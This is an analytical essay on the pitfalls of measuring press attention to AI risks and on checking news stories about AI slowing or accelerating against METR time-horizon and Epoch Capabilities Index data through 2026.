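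Hype and alarm are harder to separate for AI. *Disappointment or hype* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) discusses the term "doomsday hype" for coverage that combines very high expectations of AI's capabilities with catastrophic consequences. An investor's pitch and a warning about extinction can both start from the belief that AI will become extremely powerful, so anything that makes this belief more plausible produces more of both kinds of story. When journalists decide that AI is overrated, both may decline, even though nobody has learned anything new about whether a powerful system could be controlled. Disappointment with AI's grander promises would not remove the risk of fraud, because criminals can already clone voices with cheap tools.

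### How newspapers have covered AI

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) analyzes *New York Times* coverage of AI from 1986 to 2016. Coverage increased sharply from 2009 and was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic. In the later years, worries about loss of control, ethics and jobs grew, as did hopes for AI in medicine and education. The study covers a single newspaper and ends before chatbots became popular, so it is useful mainly as history.

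Much of the optimism comes from industry. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) analysed 399 articles published in five newspapers between 2009 and 2018. About 65 per cent cited someone from a company, and 29 per cent cited a scientist. British coverage was similar. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes 2018 research which found that nearly 60 per cent of articles about AI concerned an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

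These figures are old, and coverage of AI has grown greatly since. If companies still supply a similar share of the news, the number of AI stories each month depends partly on when they launch products. A month with three big launches would get more coverage than a month with none, even if the systems improved at the same rate in both.

Vicsek and colleagues tested whether leading American newspapers were hyping AI just before ChatGPT appeared. They analyzed 208 articles about AI published between July 2021 and June 2022: 100 from *The Wall Street Journal*, 60 from *The New York Times* and 48 from *The Washington Post*. Three graduate students coded each article for the benefits and costs it mentioned, the people it cited and the kind of language it used. The study counted extremely positive or grandiose expectations as hype, and statements that AI had fallen short of earlier expectations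 as disappointment.

Most of the articles contained neither hype nor disappointment, but disappointment was the more common of the two. *The New York Times*, for example, presented Watson, IBM's once-famous AI system, as a warning against overpromising. Benefits outweighed costs in 46 per cent of the articles and costs outweighed benefits in 37 per cent, so the tone was sober rather than hostile. Since there was also less coverage than in 2019, Vicsek and colleagues concluded that AI was not in a hype phase in these newspapers. The result covers one year, and nearly half the sample comes from the most positive of the three newspapers.

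Of the articles that cited only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71 per cent emphasised benefits, compared with 12 per cent of those that cited nobody with such a stake. This suggests that the tone of AI coverage depends heavily on what kind of event produced the story, because a reporter writing about a launch will naturally call the company and one writing about a scandal may call its critics. It doesn't prove that the sources changed the journalists' minds.

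The drawbacks these articles mentioned show why negative coverage is an ambiguous measure of risk. By far the most common complaint, in 53 per cent of the articles, was that AI didn't work well enough. Only 9 per cent mentioned unforeseen or runaway risks, about 10 per cent mentioned crime, war or security, and five of the 208 raised the fear of mass unemployment. Chuan and colleagues had also found technical shortcomings among the most frequently discussed risks. A complaint that AI is too weak and a warning that it is too powerful both count as negative, but they imply opposite things about the risks that depend on capability. A rise in negative stories could therefore mean that reporters were more worried about AI or less impressed by it.

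### When attention to AI fell

The same three newspapers provide a good test of whether fading interest means a stalled technology. Their yearly number of AI articles peaked in 2019, declined, and then surged in 2023. To a reader in early 2022, the 2019 peak would have looked like the top of a hype cycle, with the trough well under way. But some of the most important progress in the field's history came during the decline. OpenAI released GPT-3, a much larger language model than its predecessors, and DeepMind developed AlphaFold 2, which could accurately predict the shapes of most proteins. ChatGPT came out five months after the last article in Vicsek and colleagues' sample.

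A fall in attention has sometimes been justified. Linden and Fenn mention that expert systems, programs that apply rules written by specialists, attracted great excitement in the 1980s and then shrank to niche uses. In three of the five episodes with a reasonably clear outcome, the technology stalled after interest faded: expert systems, hydrogen cars and, for about a decade, electric cars. In the other two, stationary fuel cells and AI after 2019, it kept advancing. Talk of a trough in 2024, and of an AI slowdown in 2024 and 2025, would add another case of continued progress.

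Three stalls out of six is no better than chance, and these are well-known cases rather than a random sample. Still, they are enough to show that a drop in coverage doesn't reliably predict either a stall or continued progress. A forecaster who sees AI coverage drop should barely change an estimate of how fast AI is improving, and should change estimates of present harm even less, because people often go on adopting a technology after coverage falls. The exception is a drop with a known cause that bears on the technology itself, such as a string of failed products or a withdrawal of investment. The forecaster can then use that cause directly as evidence.

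## How to measure press attention to AI risks

Measuring whether coverage of AI's dangers has risen or fallen requires choosing which outlets to include, what to search for, what to count, how to sort the risks, and whether to report a count or a share. Any of these choices can produce a trend that exists only in the measurement.

### Outlets and languages

A news archive can grow because it has added newspapers, even if no newspaper is writing more about AI. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI risk incidents, draws on 674 million news articles from 2022 to 2025 and on a separate archive of 8.8 million Chinese-language articles, all from 2023. Someone who counted its Chinese incidents by year could easily find a surge in 2023 and mistake it for a rise in alarm in China.

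Missing articles also distort measurements of attention. For their six-country study of AI's negative effects, Allaham and colleagues found 178,172 links on established news sites but could download only 31,252 of the articles. The rest had disappeared or were behind paywalls and sign-up pages. Old links are more likely to be dead, so counting only downloadable articles tends to undercount the early years and make attention seem to grow. It also underrepresents outlets that charge readers.

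The mix of countries matters even more. The table covers three of the seven kinds of risk in MIT's taxonomy and gives the percentage of articles in each country's sample that mentioned each kind. An article can mention more than one.

| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6 | 32.5 | 24.2 |
| United States | 37.3 | 31.1 | 20.2 |
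| United Kingdom | 36.8 | 38.0 | 21.2 |
| Australia | 34.5 | 38.6 | 20.5 |
| India | 28.9 | 34.5 | 15.5 |
| Israel | 25.1 | 34.9 | 25.9 |

Socioeconomic and environmental harm ranked first overall, but malicious use ranked first in four of the six countries. American outlets determined the overall order because they supplied 7,893 of the 12,385 articles. If every country counts equally, malicious use is slightly ahead, at 34.9 per cent against 34.5. Either weighting is valid, but if a database added American outlets faster than others, coverage would appear to shift towards socioeconomic harm even if no newspaper had changed what it covered.

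American outlets also differ by political leaning. Allaham and colleagues grouped them using Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates the politics of news sources. Malicious use appeared in 43.1 per cent of articles from right-wing outlets and 36.2 per cent from left-wing ones. Right-wing outlets mentioned socioeconomic and environmental harm least, in 25.7 per cent of articles, but centre-right outlets mentioned it most, in 40.2 per cent, so mentions of this harm don't rise or fall steadily from left to right. The right-wing figures are less certain than the others because they come from fewer than 500 articles.

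Even when two outlets cover the same category of risk, they may be worried about different things. Discrimination appeared in 36.1 per cent of right-wing articles and 24.9 per cent of left-wing ones. The right-wing articles included complaints that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour, while the left-wing ones described police wrongly arresting a pregnant woman after a facial recognition match and mortgage software turning down black applicants. On safety failures, left-wing outlets tended to write about unreliable systems and weak safeguards, and right-wing outlets about extinction and loss of control. This contrast in safety coverage is based on selected examples, not a count. If it holds more widely, a rise in "AI safety" stories could reflect different concerns depending on which outlets published them.

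All these articles are in English, so the Israeli figures leave out the Hebrew press and the Indian figures Hindi newspapers. The language filter on the OECD's monitor offers Arabic, English, French and German, but not Chinese or Spanish.

### Search terms

For *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) searched 12 English-language news organisations for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and got 48,201 articles published between January 2022 and September 2024. Fewer than one in five were mainly about AI. Most of the others mentioned it in passing or matched for an unrelated reason, such as being about Air India. When an Air India airliner crashed in Ahmedabad in June 2025, a search for "AI" and "crash" would have shown a spike in stories that had nothing to do with artificial intelligence.

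A keyword search that includes words for danger can still count articles that aren't about AI risk. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026), a study of financial news, cites an article containing both "threat" and "artificial intelligence". The threat was government action against universities, and the article mentioned AI only because MIT had talked about beneficial uses of it. A political dispute over universities could therefore raise a keyword count of AI risk.

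The same study used software to sort its articles into 18 topics based on which words tend to appear together. Reviewers then read the 20 most typical articles in each topic and kept the topic if at least five connected AI to a real or potential harm. Under this low threshold, a topic on data and cybersecurity passed even though nine of the 20 articles made no such connection. Counting every article in that topic would partly measure how much the press was writing about cybersecurity in general.

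Journalists' vocabulary also changes. In an early account of its monitor, the OECD noted that incidents matching "generative AI" had grown rapidly since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Many of those incidents were new, but so was the phrase, and a search for it would miss most earlier stories about deepfakes. Allaham and colleagues tried to search more broadly, using 31 common phrases from *The New York Times*'s AI coverage and nine more from articles in the AI Incident Database, most of which describe AI failures.

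A fixed list of search terms gradually goes out of date, but updating it partway through produces a jump in the count on the day of the update. Rerunning each new list over the whole archive, including the years before the new terms existed, avoids both problems.

### Articles or events

Counting articles is the most direct way to measure attention, but a single news agency report that 200 newspapers reprint counts 200 times. Counting each event once avoids this, but an accident on every front page then counts the same as one reported in a single local newspaper. The OECD's monitor charts both articles and events, but its main figures count events, so they measure how many different AI harms and dangers reached the press, not how much attention they got.

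The OECD's current method turns articles into events in five steps:

1. Event Registry, the news service that supplies the monitor, groups articles about the same happening into an event and tags it with concepts. The monitor takes events with AI-related tags, such as "machine learning", "facial recognition" or "self-driving car".
2. A small language model reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger model labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
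3. The models then label the individual articles, using their text rather than the summary. The event takes the most common label among its articles, so an "incident" becomes a "hazard" if two of its three articles describe only a potential harm.
4. Another model writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country and type of harm. It works from three articles by different outlets, chosen partly for the outlets' popularity.
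5. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If not, it becomes a new entry.

The last step misses many duplicates. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles will probably be recorded as a separate event. If a family sues a chatbot company over a death, the filing, the first hearing and the settlement may come months apart and produce three entries for that one death. Long-running stories, such as court cases that last for years, therefore inflate the count.

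Mengesha and colleagues showed how large this effect can be by searching the monitor for American cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it. They found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles that discussed the problem in general rather than a particular case, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The increase fell from nearly tenfold to threefold, and there were too few cases to support any trend.

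The OECD's account of its method gives two different figures for how many incidents and hazards the monitor records each day. A summary table gives about ten, out of roughly 1,000 AI events, but a note just below it gives an average of 30. The lower figure is closer to the one AI News took from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, a six-month average of 326 a month, or about 11 a day. A series that began with one of the OECD's figures and ended with the other would show a false threefold change.

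The AI Index figures also include a peak of 435 in January 2026, a third above the six-month average. A headline based on that month alone would be much more alarming than one based on the average. The average is the better guide for a forecaster interested in the trend, although it will be slow to show a sudden change.

### The list of risks

The same team of researchers has sorted AI coverage in two different ways. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, studied articles from 27 countries, using the same index of online news, the same dates and nearly the same search terms as in their six-country study. But they didn't use MIT's taxonomy. They started with a list of risks based on government and company policies, and added categories when an article didn't fit. They identified 16,312 articles that described negative effects of AI:

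| Category | Share of articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Job losses, political deception |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Privacy violations, discrimination |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Over-reliance, harm to mental health |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Sexual images, abuse material |
| Existential | 7.2% | Extinction, loss of control |
| Environmental | 1.9% | Energy and water use |

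Environmental harm looks minor here, but MIT's taxonomy groups it with unemployment and inequality, which appeared in more than a third of American articles. A reader who saw only the category's name might think the press was preoccupied with AI's carbon emissions.

Forecasters who care about extinction need a separate category for it, because MIT's taxonomy groups it with ordinary malfunctions. That combined category appeared in 20 per cent of American articles. Suppose that extinction stories accounted for seven of those 20 percentage points and then doubled, while everything else stayed the same. A series for extinction alone would double, but the combined category would rise by only about a third.

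The list of risks that Allaham and colleagues started with did not include existential risk. They added it after reading the articles, as one of 16 new categories that also included over-reliance and harm to mental health. If they had kept to the original list, their results would have left out existential risk, even though about one article in 14 raised it. A list based on past concerns can easily miss a new one just as journalists start to write about it.

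### Sorting the stories and checking the results

Most research teams can't read tens of thousands of articles, so they use language models to sort them, then check a sample by hand themselves. A common measure of accuracy is the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the relevant items and most of the items it picks are relevant. In the six-country study, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.90 on 300 descriptions of harm that Allaham and colleagues had labelled. In the 27-country study, which had a longer list of categories, the same model scored only 0.60.

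The two people who produced the human labels agreed almost perfectly, so the labels were not the problem. Allaham and colleagues reported results only for the six categories in which the model found at least 70 per cent of the relevant descriptions. In some of these, more than a third of the descriptions the model picked belonged elsewhere according to the human labels. Many of the mistakes were defensible, since a description can fit more than one category, but the model put about 15 per cent of all the descriptions in a plainly wrong one. The figure of 7.2 per cent for existential risk is therefore a rough estimate.

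Mistakes like these usually make a real trend look smaller rather than create a false one. If 2 per cent of AI stories are about extinction, and a model finds 80 per cent of them but also wrongly includes 1 per cent of the other stories, it will report a share of about 2.6 per cent. If the real share doubles to 4 per cent, the model will report about 4.2 per cent. That is a rise of only about 60 per cent, because the false matches add about one percentage point both times.

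A change of method is a more serious problem. In November 2024, the OECD's monitor switched from older machine learning techniques to language models. The OECD is relabelling the earlier entries with the new method, but until it finishes, any comparison across that date mixes two measures. A researcher who switches to a newer model can create the same problem on a smaller scale.

A model that sorts articles can also become less accurate over time, even if the model stays the same, because the stories change. One that does well on articles about self-driving cars may do badly on articles about AI agents. Researchers can detect this by hand-checking a sample from every year, whereas a single sample from the whole period could hide it.

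### Count or share

Reported AI incidents can rise while their share of AI news falls, as the OECD found, because of a simple relationship:

number of AI incidents reported = all AI news events × share that are incidents

If the number of incidents rises while their share of AI news falls, AI news as a whole must have grown faster than incidents. Suppose a monitor records 100 incidents a month out of 10,000 AI news events, a share of 1 per cent. Some years later it records 350 incidents a month, and the share is 0.9 per cent. The monthly total must now be about 38,900 events, so incidents have grown 3.5-fold and AI news as a whole 3.9-fold.

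Measuring incident coverage as a share of all AI news removes some false trends. If the archive doubles in size, incident stories and other AI news should both roughly double, so the share will hardly move. But the share also depends on what else journalists write about AI. A year full of product launches and investment deals would push it down even if AI had hurt more people. A falling share is therefore weak evidence that AI has become safer, and a rising count of incident stories is similarly weak evidence that it has become more dangerous.

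The trend can also depend on the denominator. Suppose the press in the example above covered a million events of all kinds each month. Incidents would rise from 0.01 to 0.035 per cent of all news while falling as a share of AI news. The share of all news is the better measure of salience, while the share of AI news shows how much of AI coverage concerns harm.

Shares can mislead about single themes too. In the OECD's trends paper, which covers themes such as synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks, some themes' shares of coverage increased, some declined and some came and went. Only a count would show whether a theme with a declining share had still gained reports. If a theme made up 20 per cent of 100 reports and later 10 per cent of 350, its share would halve while its reports rose from 20 to 35.

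### No single series for the world's press

Outlets also differ in how negative their coverage is in general. Piper and Pearman collected 8,924 articles about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East, and added 4,000 others for comparison. They used two language models to identify each story's moral and classify its tone as positive, neutral or negative. North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely than those from elsewhere to carry a cautionary moral, such as one about risk, privacy or accountability.

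North American articles were more negative in general, so their caution about AI may not mean that North American journalists see more danger in it. The models classified about 33 per cent of North American AI articles as negative, compared with 13 to 15 per cent in the other regions. Among the comparison articles, about 41 per cent were negative in North America and 15 to 25 per cent elsewhere. When Piper and Pearman took tone into account, the gap in cautionary morals shrank from 15.1 points to 5.0. They concluded that North American caution about AI largely reflects a habit of negative reporting.

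That conclusion may go a little too far. An article that warns about AI is negative partly because of the warning, so adjusting for tone can remove some of the concern the researchers wanted to measure. The comparison articles are also an odd choice. They came from the same search for "AI" but were not mainly about it, and the researchers asked the models how each story presented AI, which has no sensible answer for an article about an airline. The difference in tone between the regions' AI articles is a more reliable finding, and it is large enough to distort a worldwide average whenever the mix of outlets changes.

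Ownership and audience could explain some of that difference. The Chinese sample consists of the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, and *China Daily*, which the Communist Party controls. Neither is a good guide to what most people in China read about AI. The Middle Eastern outlets are all based in the Gulf, where governments have invested heavily in AI.

Regions also differ in which dangers they cover. In the 27-country study, Allaham and colleagues found existential risk in 9 per cent of the European and Middle Eastern articles, with the lowest share in Africa. The share of articles covering content safety ranged from 6.2 per cent in Asia to 15.6 per cent in the Middle East. Right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1 per cent of their articles, compared with 6.8 per cent for left-wing outlets.

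A forecaster can avoid many of these problems by choosing a fixed group of outlets and comparing each one with its own past coverage, so that a newspaper that is always gloomy isn't mistaken for one that has become more alarmed. It also helps to track each country's coverage separately, because people in most countries use the same few AI systems. If stories about a danger multiply in American newspapers but not in British or Indian ones, the cause is more likely to be American politics or a local event than a change in the technology.

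## Checking coverage against measured AI capability

"AI risk" can mean several things, and capability is the easiest of them to measure without relying on journalists. Researchers give successive AI models the same tasks and record how many each one completes. A forecaster can therefore compare a story about AI stalling or speeding up with test results from before and after the story appeared.

### How researchers measure capability

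METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, estimates how long a task a model can complete, and calls this length the time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method. For most of the tasks, METR pays skilled people to attempt them and records their times, and it relies on estimates for the rest. It then runs a model on the same tasks several times and fits a curve to the results:

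probability of success = 1 / (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^β)

Task length means the time a person needs, and β sets how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the model usually finishes such tasks several times faster than a person would. Success also varies a lot among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

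METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these estimates, among others:

| Model | Released | Time horizon (minutes) | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

The ranges are wide for recent models because METR has few tasks hard enough to test them. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those.

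The growth rate depends on the starting year and the choice of tasks. The horizon doubled every 196 days if the trend starts in 2019, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024, which means it multiplied by about 3.6, 7 and 17 each year, respectively. METR's older set of tasks gave a doubling time of 109 days from 2024, or about a tenfold increase each year. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent, but the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate.

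By May 2026 METR's tasks had become too easy for the best models, and METR warned that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the new version added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. The article put the doubling time on the original chart at four months.

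News stories often simplify this measure so much that its meaning changes. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said in February that AI was getting twice as good roughly every seven months. But a model that can do software tasks twice as long isn't twice as good at everything, and METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was already closer to four months. The story also described the latest results as turning the dial "from feverish to panicked", six days before METR corrected a mistake that had affected its measurements.

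Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Earlier kinds of model had improved by 6 points a year. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a new record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

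A single score hides differences between subjects. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that Astra set a record in maths but trailed an older Claude model in software engineering, so a reporter could honestly have called it either a breakthrough or a disappointment. Lee also gave Astra an overall score of 166, three points below the later figure. That difference is more than two months of progress at the recent rate, so forecasters should take all their scores from one version of the index.

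A single benchmark is easier to explain, but the best models soon solve nearly all of it. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level maths problems that Epoch AI launched in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version in September 2026. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores could no longer distinguish the best models from one another.

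Even before saturation, a benchmark can make steady progress look uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a standard formula to separate a model's ability from a question's difficulty:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

The factor a reflects how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. Suppose a is 1, every question is equally hard, and ability rises by one unit each quarter, starting three units below the difficulty. The quarterly scores would be 5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88 and 95 per cent. Someone following the score in the news would read about a slow start, a surge and a plateau, though ability had risen at the same rate throughout.

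### Two stories about a slowdown

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that AI was running into limits, which came to be commonly described as "hitting a wall". The Information's *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows* (2024) said that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI* (2024) described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. In Reuters' *OpenAI and others seek new path to smarter AI* (2024), OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever said that gains from scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, had levelled off.

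The second wave followed the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many users found it underwhelming, and some wanted its predecessor back. Within a week, *The New Yorker* published Cal Newport's *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* (2025), which presented GPT-5 as a sign that progress on language models had stalled.

Epoch AI's index gives no support to either account of the overall trend. The table follows the record score from one model to another and works out the average yearly gain:

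| Period | First and last model | Gain | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to September 2024 | GPT-4 to o1-mini | 10.5 | 7 |
| September 2024 to August 2025 | o1-mini to GPT-5 | 13.4 | 15 |
| August 2025 to June 2026 | GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 | 12.5 | 15 |

The "wall" stories appeared two months into a period when progress was about twice as fast as before. Five weeks after the first of them, OpenAI released the full version of its o1 reasoning model, which scored six points above o1-mini. Epoch AI later estimated that its index began growing 90 per cent faster in April 2024 and that METR's time horizon began growing 40 per cent faster that October, both before the stories appeared.

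METR's time horizons seem to show an even bigger leap, from about six minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet nine months later. Much of that leap may come from measuring capability by how long tasks take people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Epoch AI's index is the better evidence for this period.

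The reporters were right about Orion. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and it scored 137.6, five points below o1, which was two months older. Enlarging models still helped, since GPT-4.5 was slightly above the trend for models without reasoning. But that trend was less than half as steep as the new one. The Reuters article even described the technique behind o1 as the companies' way forward. The error was to treat the limits of one method as the limits of AI, which the phrase "hitting a wall" encouraged people to do.

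Nobody could have made this comparison in November 2024, because METR's measure came out the following March and Epoch AI's index is newer. But OpenAI's *Introducing OpenAI o1-preview* (2024) had already reported in September that its reasoning model solved 83 per cent of the problems in a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13 per cent for GPT-4o. A forecaster who gave that result as much weight as the leaks about Orion would have doubted that AI progress had hit a wall.

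If AI progress stalled, it did so earlier, between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus almost a year later. The highest score on Epoch AI's index rose by only 0.3 points in that time, while newspaper coverage of AI surged. The estimate is rough, since GPT-4's score could plausibly be anywhere from 121 to 130, but it doesn't suggest that the surge in coverage reflected a surge in the best models' abilities.

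GPT-5 scored 150, almost exactly on the trend line, so the slope hardly changed. METR added the model to its chart the week it came out, with a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with about an hour and a half for o3 in April. That increase was in line with the seven-month doubling time METR had already published, so a forecaster could have checked the stories about a stall as they appeared.

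GPT-5 disappointed people partly because of its name. It was a large advance on GPT-4, which had scored 126, but OpenAI had already delivered about nine-tenths of the improvement in o1, o3 and o3-pro. GPT-5 scored 2.5 points higher than the best model of two months earlier, about what two months of normal progress should bring.

A single release is weak evidence about a trend because the normal gain between releases is small compared with the scatter. Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for a new record-holder in August 2025 runs from 147.4 to 153.5, a spread equal to about five months of progress. GPT-5 could therefore have only matched o3-pro's earlier score of 147.5 and still have been consistent with an unchanged trend.

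Waiting a few months would also not have shown whether the slowdown stories were right. The record rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-5's release and mid-November, and by then it was more than three points below the trend line. The stories looked better supported in early November than in August. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then closed most of the gap on 18 November, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro closed the rest in December.

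FrontierMath is a cruder check, but it supports the same conclusion. Scores rose from about 5 per cent, a month before GPT-5 came out, to 97.6 per cent. Two scores can't show whether progress sped up or slowed down in between, and Epoch AI revised the problems during that time, but such a rise would be very unlikely if language models had stopped improving in August 2025.

Sceptics had a stronger point about how widely the progress was spread. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that progress on three of its four measures had sped up with reasoning models. The fourth showed no acceleration. It was based on WeirdML, a benchmark that allows a model only five attempts at unusual programming problems and no outside tools. The three that sped up lean heavily on maths and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so companies can train models by rewarding correct ones. Someone who used a chatbot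 mainly for advice or editing could have been right that it had improved little for them in 2025.

### Did progress speed up again in 2026?

Good sources disagree about the latest evidence. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of Google DeepMind's AI research and development. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

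METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4.

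The cause is less certain than the speed-up. METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but thought that other factors had played a part in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident in ruling out faster growth in the computing power used for training.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. That summary omits the estimate's wide range, the lower figure for the whole industry, and the fact that the estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and checkable answers.

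Decrypt's October article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) was just as easy to misread in the other direction. It reported that AI already wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, although a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. It also reported that the company's internal capability index had risen steadily, and that the company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and investment. A month later, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, which would have surprised a forecaster who had read only Decrypt's headline.

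The two findings can both be true, because they concern different companies, and Google DeepMind assessed its whole research process while METR's main estimate came from test scores. Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check of METR's estimate. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by about 22 points a year up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. That is a 1.7-fold increase in the rate, close to METR's estimate. But Sonnet 4.5 was three points behind GPT-5 and Fable 5 set the record, so some of Anthropic's extra speed came from catching up with its rivals. The record kept rising at about the old rate until June.

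Anthropic may instead have made a single large jump and then sped up by less than METR's headline figure suggests. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of LessWrong comments, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that the data also fitted a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. METR had argued against a jump on its own, but not against this combination. The difference matters for forecasts because a jump won't necessarily happen again next year.

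Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 is about six points above Epoch AI's trend line for November, at the top of the 90 per cent range. Bogaart and colleagues call it "just one data point", and it calls for the same caution as GPT-5's unremarkable score. On this evidence, Anthropic has probably sped up by a factor of 1.3 to 2, and the industry as a whole by less. Two or three more record-setting models well above the old trend would make a general acceleration much more likely.

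Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence behind METR's conclusion. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing it could help other developers move faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an earlier gap between the company's public statements and its private beliefs. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private report, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. Journalists could report only the public version, so coverage can lag behind capability even when every reporter is careful.

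### From test scores to danger

High scores don't guarantee good performance at ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee. In one task from METR's November update, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may reflect which tasks staff choose to hand over, but the gap is far too large for a forecaster to treat a 16-hour horizon as two days of an employee's work.

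A model with these shortcomings may still be very good at breaking into computers. Models have improved fastest at tasks whose results can be checked, and finding a security flaw is one of them. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The experiment took place offline and harmed nobody, but it shows what a criminal with a small budget could attempt.

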